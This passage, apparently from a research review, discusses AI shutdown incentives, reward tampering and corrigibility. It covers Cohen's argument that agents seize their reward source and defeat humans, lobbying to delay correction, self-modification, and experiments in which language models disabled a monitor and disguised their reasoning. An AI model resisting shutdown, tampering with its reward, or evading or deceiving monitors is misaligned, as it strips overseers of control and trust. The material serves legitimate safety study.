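In the first case, the parents' agreement is a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. In the second, the parents may disagree, and then the right career depends on which parent the child asks. The child can't exploit this, because it can't predict the answers.

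In the third case, the child chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask about a career. Armstrong and colleagues make banking worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. A child scored by whatever goal it ends up with asks the mother, because her answer will make it want to be a banker. If medicine were worth 4, the child would still ask her, and would give up anything less than 6 to do so.

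Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both goals. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's, so the child has done worse by both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen with an unriggable process, and that any riggable process can be made to do it by relabelling its reward functions.

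They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, along with a weaker form of the converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of environments, has the same average reward function after every history and therefore leads to the same best behaviour.

That behaviour can still be far from what the designer wanted. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to favour white or black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and deliberately loses the game.

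### A stronger incentive to survive

The agent in the running example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, expects a utility of 8 from staying on if a person will tell it which hypothesis is true. Suppose instead that the person's answer defines the agent's goal, and that the agent can trick the person into naming H1. It then expects 10, because it will never have to accept H3 and switch itself off. It would give up to 2 units of utility to rig the answer and up to 10 to survive until it could do so, as would an agent certain of H1 from the start. By the person's real values, doing A is still worth −2 on average.

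If the agent's learning were uninfluenceable, it would gain nothing from the trick. An answer it had arranged would carry no information about what the person wanted, so the agent would still estimate A's value at −2.

The same difference affects shutdown commands. If an agent with riggable learning would learn that H3 is right when someone presses the switch, it has a reason to avoid learning this. It might leave the switch working but make sure that nobody wants to press it. A test for tampering with the switch would not detect this.

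### The box and the camera

An agent might also interfere with its source of information because it is unsure what the information refers to. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue this in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

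Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can test which is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, conclude that the camera's reading determines its reward, and try to keep that reading at 1 for ever.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this argument:

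1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and takes the value of information into account.
3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. It loses little by running the test.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward, which Cohen thinks would require taking over the world.
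6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions combine. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, and the agent must spend a day without reward preparing the paper. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then collect 1 a day instead of 0.6. If the hypothesis has probability p and the agent cares about the next n days, the test gains it an average of 0.4 · p · n in reward and loses it 0.6, so it runs the test if n is more than 1.5/p. That threshold is 150 days if p is 1 per cent and about four million years if p is one in a billion.

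The calculation assumes that nobody takes the paper down, but people would, and they would probably switch the agent off too. Cohen points out that an agent which only overwrote its reward in memory could expect to be off the next day. The agent therefore has to plan to protect both the camera and itself from people. It would never finish, because it could always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the agent for all usable energy and lose.

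An agent that couldn't win this contest would have a reason to behave well, since people would switch it off if they saw it misbehave. If Cohen is right, good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence about what a stronger one would do.

Cohen extends the argument to agents that learn from human behaviour instead of a reward signal. Such an agent might suppose that people act to bring about results in the world, or that they act to make the recording machine record human-like actions, since their actions reliably do this. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis would take over the machine and supply the recordings itself. It would then no longer have the reason described earlier to protect the people it learns from. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis than the one about the camera.

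### Do trained systems pursue their feedback?

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that records its games, so the program would never test the more complicated one. Designers might try to give other agents a similar bias, for example by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those readings as false. Cohen replies that the hypothesis "the camera's number, unless someone presses the button" would fit the training data equally well. Enough such tricks might make the unwanted hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this possibility.

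Alex Turner, who led the work on counting goals, makes a more basic objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is about training methods like PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A network trained this way need not have reward as a goal, or even represent it. On the website TurnTrout, Turner supports this with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often cheat on tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers to a test into their code, but Turner distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

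Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the blogger Gwern also disputes the original claim, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

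Cohen's reply to Turner avoids the word "reward". A program that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. It makes these observations through physical equipment, which it may be able to interfere with. The reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their goals while they work. It is weaker for agents whose training has ended, since, as *Two notions of a goal* points out, they act without learning. Language-model agents fall in between, because their weights are fixed but they still learn what to do from messages they might be able to alter.

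The experiment with Claude does little to settle the dispute. It involved one model, now several generations old, that could not stop people from undoing its changes. Cohen would not expect such a model to tamper either.

Human evolution is a possible counterexample to Cohen's argument, since it selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on what has actually happened, whereas a training algorithm can also test an agent in imagined situations. This answer is a prediction about future training methods, and evolution remains a reason to doubt that selecting for a result always produces agents that want it.

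### Fixing the source in advance

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened without its influence. An agent told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal somebody would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

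They tested this in a small grid world based on the parents example. The agent can ask a parent, pick up money (worth 10 to a banker) or pick up a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each move lowers its reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and gives each goal equal weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. The researchers treated this as the correct goal and scored both agents by it.

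| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's true average reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

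In the first case, the standard agent wastes time on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids the question because a truthful answer would lower its score. By its own calculation, it earns 4.9.

The method assumes that designers can correctly specify the counterfactual in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers who want to be able to correct the process later need a different method.

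### Making the agent indifferent to changes

Armstrong's earlier paper proposed compensating the agent for changes to its goal. When its utility function changes from u to v, its score becomes

v − E(v) + E(u),

where E(v) is what it expects to achieve under the new goal and E(u) what it would have expected under the old one. If it expects 10 from its present goal and 4 from the new one, the change adds 6 to its score. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about.

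This assumes that the agent's possible utilities are bounded and that the designers can calculate both expectations. Even then, the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It also has no reason to maintain the equipment that changes its values, and it might build other agents that lack this equipment.

### Limiting what the agent plans for

Each of Cohen's remedies removes one of the six assumptions. A myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, would lose too much of that reward by running the test. But an agent that cares about rewards until a clock runs out might stop the clock. Cohen therefore suggests sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. This assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through what the person later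 remembers.

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result it considers reasonably plausible, and defers to a human mentor if every plan looks bad. It would avoid experiments as drastic as seizing control of its own reward, provided it considers enough hypotheses to see how they could go wrong. Cohen would most like developers to train machines only to imitate people, since no person has ever taken over the world. This depends on the imitation being accurate, and it would largely rule out machines that do better than people.

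Myopia also has a part in Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts changes. Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, so that it has no need to block them by other means. The agent then receives a new reward for each action:

R_C = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates.

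Q is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused any update, and δ is a small bonus. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, and gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose an agent gets 10 for reaching a target, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it receives a shutdown request on the way. A detour to a button that blocks such requests lowers its total by 1. The bonus is 0.1.

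| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. After the transformation, it still goes straight there but accepts shutdown. It also gains nothing by steering people towards an update it would like, because its reward is calculated as though it refused every update.

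Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until somebody requests an update, and that no other goal under which the agent accepts updates does better, as measured by the original goal. The proofs assume that the original goal assigns no value to the agent keeping its goal. In practice, the agent must also predict Q well, remain myopic, and lose at least a little utility if it blocks updates in any other way. A separate version covers new agents that the agent creates, but designers must first be able to identify which actions would create agents that resist updates.

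Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it found an intention to cheat in their written reasoning. When their goal was just to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When they were told to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, because the transformation makes a bad goal easier to correct but does not improve it. The models received the goal in a prompt, so the experiment does not show whether training would instil it.

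## Whether planning requires a fixed terminal goal

The models in Hudson's experiment received their goal in a prompt, and another prompt could have given them a different one. The classical argument for self-preservation is about an agent that keeps one goal permanently, and even an agent that learns its utilities keeps its way of learning them. If an agent can plan without a permanent goal or a permanent way of learning its utilities, it may have less reason to protect its own future.

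### What a planner needs

A planning algorithm needs a model that predicts the consequences of each available action and a way to rank them. It needs the ranking only when it chooses. A car's navigation system has a map and a rule that favors shorter journeys, and the driver supplies the destination. It can plan a route to the airport today and to a hospital tomorrow without any change to the program. A system that takes its goal as an input is *goal-conditioned*.

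In the running example, one goal-conditioned planner could work under all three hypotheses. It does A when given the values under H1, does B when given those under H2, and switches itself off when given those under H3. Before it receives values, it can't rank being on against being off, so it has no reason to prefer either.

Whether the planner resists a change to its input depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it receives H1, and a person will change the input to H2 tomorrow. If its plan ends tonight, the change makes no difference to it. If its plan covers tomorrow and it ranks tomorrow's results by H1, it predicts that the change will make it do B instead of A, which lowers the value of tomorrow from 10 to −10. It would therefore give up as much as 20 units of value to prevent the change. So an agent may resist having its goal replaced even if the goal is easy to replace.

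Inputs can also combine. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of combining "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" into the goal of running the marathon without getting injured. It also argues that combining the behaviours isn't enough, because two plans that are each rational for their own goal may not make a rational plan for both. Similarly, a robot that should fetch coffee and leave its off switch alone has to plan for both requirements together. If its quickest route to the coffee relies on the switch being disabled, adding a rule about the switch afterwards leaves the robot with a bad plan.

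An agent may keep the same utility function from one plan to the next, as the chess robot does, or the same rule for learning one, as does an agent that updates a prior by observing what people do. It may also keep neither. The users of a goal-conditioned planner may choose its goals without following any rule represented in the planner, and some systems may act mostly from habit. *Contra Strong Coherence* predicts that most sophisticated systems, both in biology and in machine learning, are of this habitual kind. On this view, they run computations that correlated with past success, and context determines which ones. This differs in kind from maximising one unchanging function.

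We can always describe such a system as having a fixed goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns the highest utility to following that policy. But this description fits every possible behaviour, including switching oneself off, so we can't use it to predict whether an agent will resist shutdown. A fixed goal matters for the classical argument only if the agent uses it to compare possible futures.

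### A learning rule as a fixed goal

A value learner does compare futures, and there is a simple argument that it has a fixed goal after all. Let h be a complete history, including all the evidence the agent sees and everything it does. The agent's prior and Bayes' rule determine the probability P(Uᵢ | h) that it gives to each utility function after that history. Its overall score for the history is

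U*(h) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h) · Uᵢ(h).

The prior and the rule never change, so neither does U*. The value the agent assigns to A can rise and fall, but only because U* covers histories and not just outcomes. If the agent does A, U* assigns 10 to a history in which the evidence proves H1 and −10 to one in which the evidence proves H2.

If U* is a goal like any other, the agent should defend it. The next table shows a test of this for the agent with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, just before it receives the signal that separates H1 from H2. The agent expects a utility of 6 if nobody interferes, and it judges each change by its present prior and rule.

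| Change | Expected utility | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells it which hypothesis is true | 8 | +2 |
| New prior of 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| New prior of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | −6 |
| It stops updating on evidence | 0 | −6 |
| It concludes H1 whatever it sees | −2 | −8 |

The agent welcomes evidence, doesn't mind a change that leaves its actions the same, and would give up a lot to prevent the other changes. This supports the claim that the agent's prior and update rule act as its fixed goal. The third row should worry designers most. With the new prior, the agent would give H3 a probability of 0.6 even after the signal, and would switch itself off. Designers who realised they had given H3 too little probability would want to make this change, but the agent would lose 6 by letting them.

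However, the agent may treat the designers' request as evidence. If it thinks they are six times as likely to ask for the change when H3 is true, Bayes' rule raises the probability of H3 from 0.2 to 0.6, and the agent reaches the belief the designers wanted without anyone changing its prior. Whether a value learner resists correction therefore depends on what its rule counts as evidence. If the rule wrongly ignores such requests, the agent will resist changes to that part of the rule as it does to the rest.

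According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), if an agent's baseline utility function rewards it for accepting corrections, nobody has to overcome its incentive to protect that function. But the agent may also try to manipulate people into giving corrections that suit it. Holtman thinks this danger is greatest when a correction can make the agent less willing to accept later ones.

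In Holtman's toy example, an agent runs a car factory that can build 10 cars in each time step. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can build 9 cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. In the simulations, an agent without lobbying power built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones. An agent with any lobbying power used it to delay the press. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life.

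This agent never disobeys the button. Its reward function includes a fixed rule for responding to correction, and under that rule it does better if the correction comes late. An agent with riggable learning similarly does better with a convenient answer. In a version with moderate lobbying power, raising the post-press reward for electric cars to 2 removed the incentive to lobby, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press.

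Holtman proposes a safety layer that calculates the right balance when people press the button, and proves that it works in a large set of toy universes without hostile forces. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key elements. This tendency to defend a fixed rule helps the designers, provided they got the rule right.

### Three ways of valuing the future

The arguments above assume that an agent judges changes to its goal by its current goal. Omohundro expected any sufficiently capable agent to do this, and therefore to protect its goal, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions share it. Everitt and colleagues examined the assumption in a model of a self-modifying agent. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the utility function (or, in another version, the policy) it will have at the next step.

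"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as though rewriting itself had no effect on them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that its later self will act on the rewritten one.

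Consider an agent certain of H3, which prefers to be off, and suppose that it can first replace H3 with H1.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping H3 | Value of changing to H1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0 | +10 | Changes, then stays on and does A |
| Ignorant | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Realistic | 0 | −10 | Keeps H3 and is off |

The hedonistic agent counts A as worth 10, the utility it will assign to A after the change. The ignorant agent plans to be off and assumes it will carry out this plan whatever its utility function becomes, so the change seems harmless to it. The realistic agent foresees that it would do A, which is worth −10 under H3.

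The hedonistic agent starts with no reason to survive and acquires one by rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its only remaining task is to make sure that nobody changes the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving and be hard to stop, but that milder failures are also possible, in which the agent doesn't care whether it is on or off.

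"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that for a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that gives everything the highest score is always optimal. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to rewriting itself as to staying unchanged, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes, meaning that its later actions remain optimal under its original utility function. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard had shown only that such an agent has some optimal policy that leaves it unmodified, whereas the newer theorem covers every optimal policy.

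The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do, and it covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, not those that other people make. It also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of collecting reward, but it might hack the chess program to give reward without a win.

Everitt and colleagues also list problems with realistic agents. These agents resist designers who want to correct a faulty utility function. They may stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. They may also stop learning their values, if learning works by replacing one utility function with another.

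The next table shows this last problem for an agent that could learn which hypothesis is true. One version of the agent judges the results by its present average utility function, and the other by what it will have learned.

| Probabilities of H1, H2, H3 | Stops learning | Learns, judged by present average | Learns, judged by what it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | −1.6 | 8 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 9 |

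With the original probabilities, the first version values both A and B at −2. It predicts that learning will lead it to do one of them 80 per cent of the time, for an expected value of −1.6, so it prefers to stop learning and be switched off. Armstrong's badly designed agent made the same mistake about cakes and deaths. The second version maximises U*, so learning is a way for it to pursue the goal it already has. Both versions judge the future by a present standard, which is the agent's current opinion in the first version and its whole rule for forming opinions in the second.

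### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues proved that one way of valuing the future leads an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to value the future that way. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. Bostrom (2012), for example, combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

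In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, as a critic simplifies it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she works towards the goal on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

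The natural objection is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. Southan and colleagues accept that rational agents shouldn't normally deprive themselves of means they will need. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it later counts as having failed. When Marian decides, she wants a blue wall and can see that her choice will prevent it.

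Part of the disagreement is about what the requirement to take the means allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on the "wide-scope" reading, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can put this right by intending the means, dropping the end, or no longer believing that the means are necessary. If dropping the end is always allowed, Marian has done nothing wrong. But the encyclopedia also reports the objection that these three responses don't seem equally rational.

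Other critics think the argument covers only very short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can take either of two actions that each produce 10, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. The agent is indifferent between them if it counts only the next step, but prefers to keep its goal if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make. One critic notes, as an exception, that an agent that plans two steps ahead and wants to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the part about killing after the first step, as long as killing wouldn't help it make more paperclips in the second. By its own calculation this change is harmless, like the ones a realistic agent makes.

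Southan replies that an agent can look far ahead, using its present goal to do so, and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens when the agent no longer has that goal. On Southan's account, the argument doesn't depend on the agent being short-sighted or judging the future by its later goals, as a hedonistic agent would.

This position is hard to turn into a planning algorithm. Suppose an agent tries to minimise its failures to achieve whatever goals it has at the time. If Marian keeps her goal and has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling the wall, she can expect 0.1 failures, while if she drops the goal she can expect none. Such an agent would abandon anything difficult. Southan rejects this, saying that dropping a goal doesn't satisfy anything and that the argument isn't a prediction about what agents will do. But a planner has to compare keeping the goal with dropping it, and the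 argument includes no score for dropping it.

If the argument is sound, it seems to apply to shutdown too. An agent that is off arguably has no goals, so letting somebody switch it off would never cause it to fail at a goal it still had. The coffee robot could then leave its switch alone without being irrational. But it would still give each possible future the same score, so a robot programmed to select the future with the highest score would still disable the switch.

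The critics' deeper complaint is that Southan and colleagues describe goals that nobody cares about achieving. One critic compares this to telling your boss that you have a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it. Southan defines a terminal goal more broadly, as any end that an agent pursues for its own sake, but agrees that this is the right place to challenge the argument. Southan also finds it plausible that AI systems will keep their goals for other reasons, such as having been built with human-like attachments. Southan and colleagues dispute the claim that means-rationality alone requires agents to keep their goals. That claim is stronger than either Everitt and colleagues' theorem or Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to keep them.

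### Revising ends on purpose

A more radical suggestion is that capable agents will tend to change their values. An advanced system would realise that its designers had supplied its original goals and, having become more intelligent than they were, might think itself better placed to choose. If so, those original goals would hardly matter in the long run.

The usual reply is that wanting to choose one's own goals is itself a goal, and a rather specific one. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't care where that goal came from. This reply is convincing for an agent with a fixed utility function, but less so if nobody can build highly intelligent agents of that kind, and all practical ones are confused about their goals, as people are, and have to work them out by something like philosophy. Capable agents might then commonly revise their values without doing so as a means to another goal.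 Agents might also change their goals by accident if it turns out to be difficult to keep a goal stable through self-improvement.

Some philosophers think working out one's ends is a normal part of deciding what to do. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Someone who wants an enjoyable evening has to decide what would count as one before looking for ways to have it. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action III* discusses how to pursue indeterminate ends. It describes even baking a cake as a "gappy" action, because some of what the baker does in the meantime is not a means to making the cake.

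A planner of this kind still needs a ranking when it acts, but it can form one while it deliberates. If it trusts its future deliberation, it has the same reason to keep running as an agent that expects to learn its utilities. If it doesn't, it resembles an agent that expects someone else to rewrite its goal, and it may prefer to act on its current ranking.

### Staying alive without an outcome to aim for

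Researchers have also built agents that have no particular outcome to bring about, and many of them avoid dying. One design uses *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original definition as

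max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions and Oₙ is what it observes after them. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If there is no chance involved, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations that the agent can bring about.

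In the running example, suppose that an agent in the waiting room can stay there or move to A, B or Off, and can tell all four apart. Its one-step empowerment is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In Off it can bring about only one observation, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and say that maximising empowerment provides a natural drive to avoid it. But the agent can't leave A or B either, so its empowerment there is also 0. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore stay in the waiting room for ever, avoiding A and B as much as Off. POWER also depends on what the states are worth, so in the earlier example it distinguished A and B from Off.

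Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that no goal appears in its own, more general formula. Empowerment is still a fixed objective, and designers have to choose how many steps ahead the agent looks. They also have to choose what *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls a sensor, which selects the parts of the future that the agent tries to control. If the sensor can't distinguish A from B, the empowerment of the waiting room falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits.

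Another design rewards curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. An agent's reward at each step was the error in its prediction of what would happen next, so it did best by finding situations it couldn't yet predict.

Burda and colleagues took care not to reward survival by accident. In some games, such as Breakout, an agent can get a high score by collecting a point for every step it is alive. An algorithm that treats death as the end of all reward could learn to avoid death for that reason. They therefore removed the signal that marks the end of a game and treated death as an ordinary event, after which the game restarted and the agent kept collecting rewards.

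The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during play, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. Agents using one method of processing the images scored higher than an agent that acted at random in about three quarters of the Atari games.

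These agents avoid death because it leads to nothing new. If dying had led somewhere new each time, the same reward would have encouraged them to die. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-driven agents played worse than random. In one maze, the agent could press a control to switch a television to a random channel, and the unpredictable pictures drastically slowed its progress towards the goal.

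The curious agent's ranking of situations changes constantly, because a scene stops being rewarding once the agent can predict it. The rule that turns prediction errors into rewards stays fixed, as does the method of processing images, which affects which errors count. This is a working example of an agent whose preferences between states change from plan to plan under a fixed objective.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, designed agents that try to keep their future varied. The agent maximises the expected value of

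Σₜ γᵗ · (α · H(actions) + β · H(next states)).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and α and β are weights. Both entropies stay at zero once the agent enters a state that it can never leave and where only one action is available. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe their framework as implicitly including a survival instinct, though the agent prefers to survive only because it must survive to keep moving.

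To see how strong this preference is, suppose that α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, and that a living agent always has nine actions. Choosing evenly among them has an entropy of ln 9, about 2.2, so an endless life is worth 2.2/(1 − 0.9), or about 22, and death is worth 0. If the agent comes to a fork where one action leads to that life and the other to death, the optimal policy chooses death about once in 390 million times. The probability isn't exactly zero because the agent also values variety in its choices at the fork.

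In one experiment, an agent moved around four rooms with a little food in each, losing a unit of energy at every step. When it had plenty of energy, it wandered through all the rooms, and when it was close to starving, it headed for food with little or no randomness. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved at random soon died. In another experiment, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive also lured the cat around the obstacle, but went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers had adjusted the second mouse to live as long as the first on average, so the two differed in how varied their behaviour was, not in how well they survived.

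In the four rooms, they also tested empowerment agents, which alternated endlessly between the food and the middle of a room, where they could reach the most places. With a positive β, the variety-seeking agents sometimes accepted danger. When balancing a pole on a cart, they spent more time in the half of the track where their actions could fail at random, and under some settings this considerably shortened their lives. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would not have shortened its life for more variety.

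The objective of these agents is as fixed as the chess robot's. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* writes it as a reward function, which is unusual in that the reward depends on the agent's own action probabilities. The weights, the discount factor and the set of actions available in each state don't change as the agent learns. The objective also satisfies the classical argument's premise that being off scores lower than continuing to act, because death scores 0 and a varied life scores more.

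A small change to the objective removes this difference. Suppose the agent's reward is the entropy of its actions minus the largest entropy possible in its current state. An agent choosing evenly among nine actions gets ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, and a dead agent with one action gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. A living agent can therefore never get more reward than a dead one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with this objective moves entirely at random, even when some of its moves would kill it.

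## What language-model agents do when they are to be shut down

The designers of the curious and variety-seeking agents wrote down their objectives, so anyone can calculate whether death scores lower than life. Nobody writes such a formula for a language model such as GPT or Claude. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of mostly human-written text, then adjust it by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. The model learns dispositions from this training, but not necessarily anything like a utility function. It becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and gives it a task in a prompt.

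### Whether language models have utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model's answers vary, so they asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and looked for the values that best fitted the choices. In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

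Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 yields a number below z. If the means differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. No set of values fits well if the choices run in cycles.

The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and to valuing a situation for what it was likely to lead to, as an agent with instrumental subgoals would. Two other results concern self-preservation. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less inclined to accept futures in which their stronger preferences had reversed, much like an agent that judges changes to its goal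 by its present goal. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

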